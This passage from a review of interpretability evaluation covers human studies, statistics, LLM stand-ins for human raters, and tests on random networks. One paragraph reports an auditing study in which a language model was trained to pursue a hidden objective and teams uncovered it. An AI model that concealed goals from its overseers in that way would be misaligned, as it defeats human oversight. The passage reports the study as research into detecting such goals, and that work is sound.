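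Wording mattered too, and "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these trials, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Few participants knew enough to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. When a question has more than two options, people can notice that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right, so a test that records only their final answers will miss any improvement in noticing mistakes.

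### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither figure differed significantly depending on whether the AI gave an explanation.

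Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered far more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, as one would expect from the argument about verification.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers. The overall pattern was similar: people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 results allow the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002).

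That result is not yet evidence that explanations help people judge the AI. In the decision tasks, the AI alone scored well above people alone, so an explanation that only made people accept more of its answers would also have raised their scores. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The result is a good reason to run experiments in which the explanation is the only difference between conditions and the model makes enough mistakes to matter.

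### Finding a fault in a model

Sometimes the decision is about the model itself, for example whether a hospital should use it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made faulty image classifiers by adding a cue to the training pictures: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures changed its answer to the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time. Knowing which models were faulty gave them a reference answer.

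In their user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible planted cues. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: highlighted pixels, scores for how much named concepts mattered, or the training pictures that had influenced the model most. The table gives the median recommendations.

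| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who did not know what to look for. The medians are slightly better than that conclusion suggests, since people without a warning rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one if they saw highlights or concept scores. But they still gave the faulty model a 3, the middle of the scale, which would not stop a hospital from using it.

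The methods have limits even when users pay close attention. Highlights can mark a tag only if the user happens to inspect a picture that has one, and concept scores cover only the concepts someone thought to include. A blurred background is hard to recognise as the cause even when the highlights cover it. In the researchers' automatic tests, highlights also tended to mark the planted cue when the model was ignoring it, so a user looking for faults could reject a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful assessment of some methods and proposes a way to compare them when the cue is unknown.

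Searchers with more time and better tools may do better. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. This task is much closer to real fault-finding than rating on a five-point scale, and a team is unlikely to name the planted objective by guessing. But the teams could combine techniques, so their success does not show how much the explanations of latents contributed. An experimenter could measure this by giving some teams the same model, data and time, but no explanations.

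## Sample size, chance and agreement between evaluators

The auditing experiment had only four teams, so one team's luck could have changed the success rate by 25 percentage points. Small samples are a problem for every test with people, but their effect is easiest to calculate for a forced-choice test, because the score expected from guessing is known.

### How many latents pass by luck

Suppose an evaluator answers ten intruder questions about each latent, and a latent counts as interpretable if at least five answers are right. The pass mark is hypothetical, but the other numbers are close to those of Paulo and Belrose, who had five options per question and answered only eight questions for some latents. A guesser is right with probability 0.2, so the chance of exactly *k* right answers in *n* trials is

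*P*(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials are the right ones. With ten trials, the chance is 2.6% for five right answers, 0.6% for six and under 0.1% for seven or more, which adds up to 3.3%. If the evaluator were guessing on all 105 latents in Paulo and Belrose's study, three or four would pass. With a pass mark of four, a guesser passes 12% of the time, and about 13 latents would get through.

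Three or four lucky passes matter little if 70 latents pass, but a great deal if only six do. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one lucky pass below 5%, each latent's chance of passing by luck must be below 0.05 ÷ 105, or 0.048%. With ten trials, a latent then needs at least eight right answers to pass. The last column of the table shows how this lowers the chance of passing for a latent on which the evaluator is right 60% of the time in the long run.

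| Trials | Right answers needed | Chance that a guesser passes | Lucky passes if all 105 are guesses | Chance that a 60% latent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 12.7 | 95% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3% | 3.4 | 83% |
| 10 | 8 (corrected) | 0.008% | 0.01 | 17% |
| 40 | 20 | 0.002% | 0.002 | 93% |
| 40 | 18 (corrected) | 0.03% | 0.03 | 98% |

With ten trials, the correction removes the lucky passes but also most of the readable latents. Running 40 trials lets the evaluator exclude lucky passes and still keep the readable latents. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of lucky passes among all passes, so it suits a search for latents to study further.

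*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for multiple tests, the standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model with random weights. Some summaries of the model's activity correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

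*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the protein study mentioned earlier, shows how more trials make passing by luck less likely. Jedryszek and Crook scored 141 latents with 24 to 54 five-option questions each (median 42). Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, answered all the questions, and no people took part. A latent passed if at least half the answers were right, and 17 did. Even with 24 questions, random guessing would succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts, so chance alone would produce an average of at most about 0.14 passes across the 141 latents.

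Their software also flags every latent on which the evaluator's accuracy is above chance at the 5% significance level, without correcting for multiple comparisons. It flags 61 latents, up to seven of which could be due to chance. Most of the others probably do have a pattern that Claude could sometimes detect, but an evaluator can meet this threshold while getting two thirds of the questions wrong, since 14 right answers out of 42 are enough.

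Corrections for multiple tests account only for the tests that researchers count. Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether latents that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained are easier to interpret. An earlier comparison had found no difference, and they chose the sample of 141 knowing where an effect was likely. They disclose this, which lets readers discount the result. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing their plan before they collect data.

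### Generalising over people and items

Paulo and Belrose's human results come from two people and 105 latents, so they are a poor guide to how other people would do. Chiaburu and colleagues started with 21 people but used only two latents, so their results are a poor guide to other latents. Collecting more answers from the same people about the same latents would not fix either problem.

Answers from the same person or about the same item are not independent. A careful participant tends to do better on every question, and a latent that responds to "kg" is easy for everyone. If two people give 1,500 answers and the researcher analyses them as 1,500 independent observations, the result will look far more certain than it is.

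The psychologist Herbert Clark described the same error in studies of words in 1973. He used a thought experiment that Coleman had proposed in 1964, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs and finds that people score significantly higher on the nouns. Another picks different nouns and verbs and finds the reverse. Each result may hold for the words in that experiment, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

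A mixed-effects model deals with people and items together. Suppose participants rate labels that two methods wrote for the same latents. In the version that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applies to human ratings, each rating *y* is

*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + (*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*) + (*t*₀ + *t*₁*x*) + *e*

Here *x* is 0 for method A and 1 for method B, *β*₀ is the average rating for A, and *β*₁ is the average advantage of B, the quantity of interest. *w*₀ is how generously the participant rates in general, and *w*₁ is how much more than average the participant favours B. *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the corresponding terms for the latent, and *e* is whatever remains. The model treats participants and latents as random draws from larger populations. If *w*₁ varies a lot and there are few participants, the estimate of *β*₁ stays uncertain however many labels each participant rates. For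 right-or-wrong answers, the same sum without *e* gives the log odds of a right answer. According to *DEPART* (2026), such models are standard in psycholinguistics.

The choice of unit of analysis can change a study's conclusion. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the output of eight systems on a multilingual benchmark for emotional writing. The differences between systems were highly significant (*p* < 10⁻¹⁶) with items as the unit of analysis, which the paper calls near-universal practice in language processing. They were not significant (*p* = 0.76) when the analysis treated the annotators as a sample of possible annotators. All three annotators favoured the same system in only five of the 28 pairs. The systems may still differ in quality, since three annotators could reveal only a very large and consistent difference, but a fourth annotator might well have ranked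 them differently.

Researchers can work out how many participants they need before they start. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* simulates 200 experiments for each design and counts how many detect the effect. Baer and colleagues chose about 50 people per group because this gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Their comparison between fully correct and 85% correct highlights was inconclusive, with a difference of 6.5 points.

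### Agreement beyond chance

When no right answer is available, researchers often report how far raters agree. Raw agreement can be high simply because both raters approve nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters judge whether each label is correct in two sets of 100 labels. Each rater approves 90 labels in the first set and 50 in the second.

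| | Each approves 90 | Each approves 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 82 | 42 |
| Only the first approves | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second approves | 8 | 8 |
| Both reject | 2 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| κ | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the left column, two raters who approve 90% of labels at random would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. The actual raters rejected so few labels that the data contain little evidence on whether they recognise the same faults, so the kappa of 0.11 doesn't prove that they are careless. A set with more faulty labels would be a better test. It helps to publish the four counts along with kappa. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), two language-model raters agreed on 22 of 24 items, but kappa was only 0.70.

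A correlation measures how closely two evaluators' scores rise and fall together, even if one evaluator consistently scores lower. The high correlation between Paulo's and Belrose's own scores, for example, would be just as high if one of them had scored every latent 20 points lower.

Agreement also doesn't show that raters are correct when they share the same mistake or the same incomplete evidence. In the test by Chang and colleagues, seven workers chose the same wrong answer, "taxis".

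Raters can also disagree because they read the label differently, as with "units of measurement" and "10 days". Averaging their answers hides this ambiguity. To distinguish ambiguity from carelessness, the experimenter can repeat some items later in the session. A rater who gives the same answer both times but disagrees with her colleague probably reads the label differently, whereas one who changes her answer is unsure or not paying attention.

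### Choosing and checking evaluators

Researchers who evaluate their own method understand the task and cost nothing extra, but they want it to succeed and know what its output usually looks like. They can at least hide from themselves which labels come from their method.

Paid online workers have less at stake and are easy to recruit in large numbers. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) needed 318 participants according to a power analysis, and recruited 320 through the website Prolific, at $6.10 for an estimated 15 minutes. Only four were excluded for failing attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), by contrast, 53 participants (41.4%) failed at least one of three checks, such as whether 6 + 19 = 15. The researchers had decided in advance to keep everyone with complete ratings in the main analysis. Excluding people after seeing the results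 would have given them another way to find a significant effect by luck. Leaving out those who failed gave almost the same results. Because failure rates differed so much between the two studies, a report that participants passed attention checks means little unless it includes the questions.

Judging a label such as "zinc-coordination residues" requires specialists, who are scarce. Expertise can also distort a comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to specialists in the subject, or the reverse. Only nine of the 116 groups of participants in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) knew both the subject and machine learning.

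Evaluators should see items in random order because people learn and tire as they work. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the photographs for each participant. The position of the correct answer should also be random. In the protein study, Claude was right 28% of the time when the intruder came first and 40% when it came last. Because the positions were random, this difference added noise but did not favour particular latents, and a guesser who always picks the first option would still score 20% on average.

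### Control items

An experimenter should know that a test can produce a high score before trusting a low one. Jedryszek and Crook included 20 latents that respond to a single amino acid. These should have been easy, but Claude at first found the intruder only 17% of the time because a limit of 16 tokens per answer left it no room to reason. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without these latents, the researchers could have concluded that the other latents were unreadable when the test was at fault. Human participants who fail easy items may likewise have misunderstood the instructions.

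Impossible items check for the opposite error. When all five pieces of protein came from different latents, Claude scored 17%, close to chance, as it should. In rating studies, the experimenter can shuffle the labels so that each appears with another latent's examples. If raters approve 85% of the real labels and 60% of the shuffled ones, most of the approval doesn't depend on the labels being right. The experimenter can also explain an untrained network by the same method, since such explanations sometimes look nearly as good as those of a trained one.

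Controls can also show that the real guessing level is above 20%. In the protein study, every activating example was centred on the point of strongest activation. If Jedryszek and Crook had highlighted random positions in the intruder, a program given only the highlight positions would have identified the intruder 80% of the time. Instead, they copied a highlight pattern into the intruder from another of the latent's own examples, and the program's score fell to 20.4%.

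They also compared Claude with a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted. The rule was right on 36% of all questions and Claude on 34%, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. On 150 questions where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other examples, Claude did no better than guessing. The 17 passes were not due to luck, but they provide little evidence that Claude recognised anything more than the amino acids.

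### How often researchers test with people

Audits give very different figures depending on which papers they count. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and found that 128, or 0.7% of all 18,254, had tested explanations with people. The true share is probably higher, because a paper can report a human study without using any of those phrases in its title or abstract.

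*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found user studies in 11%. This figure is rough because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' own on only 88% of 25 spot checks. The 12% error rate is about as large as the share of papers with user studies. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that found user studies in 22%. In both reviews, most papers included no test with people.

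Existing studies are often small. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The mean was 95, and 81 of the studies had fewer than 100. The healthcare review found an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the quantitative studies had 16 or fewer. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants. Many of the papers only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

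In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size and 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general. Studies that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. The figures in these reviews concern participants, so they don't show how many studies had many people judge only a few labels or explanations.

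## Using language models in place of human evaluators

Even a study with hundreds of participants can cover only a small part of a large autoencoder. If a person needed five minutes to judge a label, a million labels would take over 83,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore often use a formula or language model to evaluate labels instead of a person. Paulo and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 70B can score 100,000 labels on 100 texts each for about $600 to $700, depending on the method.

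### Four ways to score one label

In their instructions to the scoring model, Paulo and colleagues use the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position".

Simulation scoring comes from OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-2. One language model writes the label. A second reads it and predicts how strongly the unit responds to each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. With invented numbers, a short text might give this:

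| | Patriots | tight | end | Rob | Gronkowski |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.88. It falls short of 1 mainly because the model predicted that the player's surname would activate the latent. In OpenAI's study, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI describes most of those neurons as not very interesting.

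In detection, the model receives the label and five texts in random order, and answers only yes or no to whether each text activates the latent. The correct answer is yes for the text about Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

In fuzzing, the model decides whether the marked words in each text are the right ones. Marking "tight end" is correct, while marking "about" and "men" in a sentence about football coaches is not. Paulo and colleagues tested over 500 latents, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts for each, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The median accuracy was 74% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, compared with 51% for random labels.

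In rubric scoring, the evaluator uses a written scale to grade how well the label fits a text. Paulo and colleagues gave human raters four options: the label is unrelated to the text, is vaguely related, is present but incomplete, or describes the activation. A language model can use the same scale. The football label would get the top grade for the text about Gronkowski and the lowest for the one about months.

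The sample answers in the instructions show that even a simple label is hard to apply. The detection sample gives "no" for a text about a "defensive end", although that is a football position, but the fuzzing sample gives "yes" for a mark on "end" in the same phrase. People would probably also disagree about whether "specifically" excludes other positions.

The methods can give very different scores to the same label. One latent is active on "is" in texts such as "This is needed because". Its label, which begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 90% in fuzzing but 43% in detection. The label identifies the right word but is little help in picking out the texts that activate the latent, since most texts contain such a verb. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 97% in fuzzing but had a correlation of only 0.19 in simulation, where the model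 had to identify which parts of the address activate the latent.

As in tests with people, random texts rarely reveal that a label is too broad. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would still score very well in detection. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most human studies of neuron explanations check only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, so they measure only recall.

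### Comparing the stand-in with people

Testing whether a label predicts a latent's activations doesn't require people, because the predictions can be checked against the real activations. But if the test is meant to show that people can understand the label, a language model can replace them only if it gives the results they would give. Researchers can validate the model by having it and people do the same task on the same items and comparing their answers.

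OpenAI paid contractors to write and score explanations, and found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on OpenAI's paper, report that people preferred explanations with higher simulation scores, but that models still predicted activations less well than people did. The check on preferences addressed the worry that an explanation might help one language model predict a neuron through wording that means nothing to a human reader. Because people generally preferred high-scoring explanations, this is probably uncommon, but it could still happen with individual labels.

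Paulo and colleagues had people grade 81 labels on the four-step scale, using 700 texts in all. The rank correlation with these grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 labels, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so it's unclear which method matches people's grades best. People graded labels while the model predicted activations or sorted texts, so the study didn't compare them on the same task, and we don't know how well people would have done at fuzzing.

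A high correlation can also hide errors on the labels that matter most. Suppose a researcher has 100 labels but cares only about ten, which are for latents that supposedly detect deception. People approve 50 of the other labels and reject 40, and the model agrees with them every time. People also reject all ten deception labels, but the model approves them. If people are right, the model is wrong about all ten, yet the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is still 0.82. The correlation of 0.83 between Claude and people on intruder tests does not rule out a similar cluster of errors.

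Researchers tend to use the labels with the highest scores, which makes the language model's scoring errors a bigger problem because these labels include the ones it overrated. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found that scores no longer predicted accuracy among the best-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 neurons.

### A statistical test for replacing annotators

Human evaluators do not always agree with each other, so a language model that replaces them should not have to match them perfectly. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare the model with individual people. At least three people judge the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the others.

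Suppose three people rate a text's fit to a label 4, 5 and 2, and the model rates it 4. Distance here is the root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Person left out | Remaining ratings | Model's distance | Person's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4) | 5, 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Second (5) | 4, 2 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Third (2) | 4, 5 | 0.71 | 2.55 |

The model beats the second and third people and ties with the first. A tie counts for both sides. Over all items, let *ρ*ₘ be the share on which the model does at least as well as a given person, and *ρ*ₕ the share on which that person does at least as well as the model. The model wins against that person if a significance test supports

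*ρ*ₘ > *ρ*ₕ − *ε*

It passes if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for multiple tests.

The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for online workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model can therefore pass while doing worse than the people it replaces, and it gets the most leeway against experts. If *ρ*ₕ is 0.80 and *ρ*ₘ is 0.65, the model can still win against an expert, given enough items. That may be a fair trade for someone labelling a large dataset on a budget, but it makes less sense for a researcher who hired experts because mistakes have serious consequences.

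The test also takes the group's shared answer as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal stand-in always gives the majority's answer. In the intruder question where seven of eight workers wrongly chose "taxis", the ideal stand-in would choose "taxis" too. The test therefore suits researchers who want to predict people's answers, but not those who want the correct answer.

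Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. Whether a model passed often depended on the exact question. When judging photographs of skin lesions, for example, every model that could process images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A single result for the whole dataset would hide this difference, even though a doctor looking for melanoma needs to assess all three features.

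In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version that does not require the same people to judge every item, which suits studies with many online workers. It replaces one human answer per item with the model's and measures whether agreement within the panel falls. By default, a model passes if disagreement rises by at most 10%. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, 95 passed (47%). Some of the extra passes may be luck, since each model had several attempts. These results suggest that researchers should test a model on a new task before using it to replace people.

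### A stand-in for judging topics

In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) had people and language models do the same three steps on topics from Wikipedia articles and summaries of US legislation. Each participant read 15 keywords and seven documents from one topic and named it, then rated from 1 to 5 how well seven other documents fit that name, and finally ranked those seven. The researchers recruited at least four online workers for each of the 48 topics. The language models ranked the documents by comparing them two at a time, because ranking all seven at once was impractical.

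On single documents, GPT-4o-mini did at least as well as a randomly chosen worker in 56% to 71% of cases, depending on the step and the dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the range was 22% to 53%. But researchers usually want to know which topics are good, and the language models' ratings matched human ratings less closely on that question. The study scored each topic by how well the ratings matched the topic model's own ordering of the documents, then compared the topic rankings based on human and machine ratings. Nearly all the correlations were below 0.5.

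Individual workers did not do much better than GPT-4o-mini, and a single annotator of either kind is a poor basis for ranking topics. On Wikipedia topics, the ranking from one worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the other workers' ranking, compared with 0.22 for the model. On legislation, the correlations were 0.09 for the worker and 0.31 for the model.

Hoyle and colleagues also point out that disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a bad topic. A model that stands in for one person cannot reveal such disagreement. Asking the same model several times would not solve the problem, because people may disagree for reasons that don't affect the model, such as having different knowledge of the subject.

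### Similar scores for trained and random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

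For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. A control version with trained weights scored close to chance. It received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so its latents could not respond consistently to particular words.

The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

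*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token *i*. If a latent responds to only one token, the entropy is 0. If it responds equally to four, the entropy is 2 bits. Entropy tended to be lower in the random networks, whose latents often responded to just one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, it rose in later layers, where researchers expect to find more abstract concepts.

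A label for a latent that responds to a single word is easy to write and check, so the high scores may be accurate. People might well have given similar scores, since the annotators in the BERT study found patterns in most of the sentence sets for random directions. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores do not guarantee that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned. They recommend reporting scores for a random network alongside those for the trained network and developing measures of how abstract latents are.

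In earlier work, however, automatic scores did separate trained from random networks in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that they also saw a gap in their smallest models, but that it narrowed as the models grew. They add that chess differs from language, where meaningful concepts tend to be rare. They also raise the possibility that a random network passes on patterns already present in the text, and that the autoencoder may describe these accurately. This would defend the autoencoder, but it wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know what the model learned in training.

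### When the model and people know different things

If a language model sorts texts correctly using the football label, this shows that the pattern exists and that the label conveys it to a reader with the model's knowledge. Someone who has never watched American football could fail the same test because they may not know that a "tackle" can be a player. If some units represent concepts that people have no words for, as OpenAI suggests, a model might still recognise them from examples.

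Claude showed no sign of relying on such patterns in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, but stronger models may, so researchers have to repeat the comparison with people when they change evaluators. They could give people the same test on a random sample of the latents on which the model succeeded. If people failed on 12 of 60, researchers would estimate that people fail on about 20% of all the latents the model got right, with a confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%.

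The model can also lack the necessary knowledge. Omar and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Szymanski and colleagues (2025), in which language models disagreed with experts even when the models' responses seemed fluent or confident. The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that experts may be harder to replace than non-experts. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on each of the seven datasets with non-expert annotators. On two of the three datasets with expert annotators, no model passed, despite the larger allowance.

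Something other than missing knowledge could explain these results. In one of the two datasets, experts rated summaries of texts. GPT-4o-mini passed on this dataset after seeing four sample ratings, so its main problem was probably how it used the scale. On the other dataset, which compared conversations with chatbots, no prompting method was enough. But only about two experts judged each item, and they agreed just 66% of the time, which makes the test harder to pass.

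The third expert dataset contains ratings of the emotional support that language models gave to queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed overall, but every model failed on four of the ten aspects. Calderon and colleagues note that the models tended to do poorly on judgements that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

In specialist fields, low scores from a language model used in place of human evaluators are ambiguous. When Claude failed to find the intruder for most latents of the protein model, those latents may have had no clear pattern, or Claude may not have known enough biochemistry to see one. Biochemists could help settle this by taking the same test on a sample of the latents where Claude failed.

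## Evaluators who do not know the subject

Human evaluators can be in the position Claude was in with the protein model. For example, a topic model produced the words "spore", "basidia", "spores", "mycologist" and "hyphae" from Wikipedia articles. These words obviously belong together to a mycologist, who knows that basidia are the cells on which mushrooms form their spores and that hyphae are the threads that make up a fungus. Someone who knows only the word "spore" may find the list incoherent.

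A low score can therefore mean that the topic is bad or that the evaluators are uninformed. Asking more laypeople doesn't settle which, because people guess in both cases. Suppose laypeople and mycologists take an intruder test with six words per question, so that guessing is right 17% of the time. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Share who find the intruder | Laypeople | Mycologists |
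|---|---|---|
| Fungus topic | 30% | 90% |
| Technical terms from unrelated fields | 20% | 20% |

The laypeople's scores barely distinguish a good topic from an incoherent one, but the mycologists' scores do. If no mycologists are available, the experimenter can test laypeople on groups known to be good, such as terms from one chapter of a mycology textbook. If they fail on those too, their low scores on machine-made topics are weak evidence that those topics are bad. Chang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by removing proper nouns from their texts, but removing all specialist words from a specialist topic would leave nothing to test.

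### Asking people whether they know the words

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) measured how much unfamiliar words affect evaluators' answers. It compared three topic models: latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the classical method, and two newer neural models called D-VAE and ETM. Each model produced 50 topics from Wikipedia articles and 50 from the New York Times. At least 15 online workers answered each question. They either rated how related a topic's ten top words were, from 1 to 3, or tried to spot an outside word mixed in with five of those words.

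The workers also reported whether they knew the words. In the intruder test, they chose one of three statements: they knew most of the words, they did not but could still answer confidently, or they did not and so could not answer confidently.

At the time, researchers mostly compared topic models by automated coherence. The usual measure, NPMI, scores a topic by how often its top words appear near each other. For a pair of words *a* and *b*,

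NPMI = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] ÷ −log *P*(*a*, *b*)

where *P*(*a*) is the share of short stretches of text that contain *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both. The score is 0 if the words meet only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they never occur apart. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed 40 papers that claimed better coherence for a neural topic model, and none had tested the claim systematically with people.

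D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, with LDA second, but people's judgements produced no clear winner. D-VAE did better in the intruder test and LDA in the ratings, and the averages were close in both, at 70% to 80% correct and 2.5 to 2.8 points. To see how often such disagreements occur, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. Depending on the task and texts, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI did not appear in people's judgements. The best automated measure they tried was still wrong in about a fifth of such cases.

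Unfamiliar words explain part of the disagreement. Workers knew most of the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. Fewer workers tended to know the words in topics with higher automated scores (a correlation of −0.29). The NPMI formula favours rare words. If two words each occur in 1% of the stretches, and half of the stretches with one also contain the other, NPMI is 0.74. If they each occur in 0.01%, with the same overlap, it is 0.86.

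When the researchers excluded answers from people who did not know the words, D-VAE's scores rose substantially in both tasks. The fungus topic's rating averaged 2.6 among people who knew the words and 2.1 among those who did not. Automated scores also agreed better with the remaining ratings, and the correlation for NPMI based on Wikipedia rose from 0.44 to 0.54. But there were still false winners. The best measure was wrong about one time in six, and the rate for NPMI compared with the intruder test went from 40–42% to 41–54%.

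People sorted themselves into the two groups in these comparisons. A worker who sees no connection between "basidia" and "hyphae" may conclude from this that she does not know the words well enough. The gap between 2.1 and 2.6 may therefore overstate the effect of knowledge alone.

The familiarity question also misses other kinds of ignorance. Everyone knows the words "bedroom", "room", "bath", "taxes", "year", "market", "listed", "kitchen", "broker" and "weeks", but only 23% of workers found the intruder in this topic. The words are typical of property listings in the New York Times. An obituary topic, with "condolences", "mourns" and "heartfelt", also scored 23%, although the instructions mentioned that the newspaper prints obituaries.

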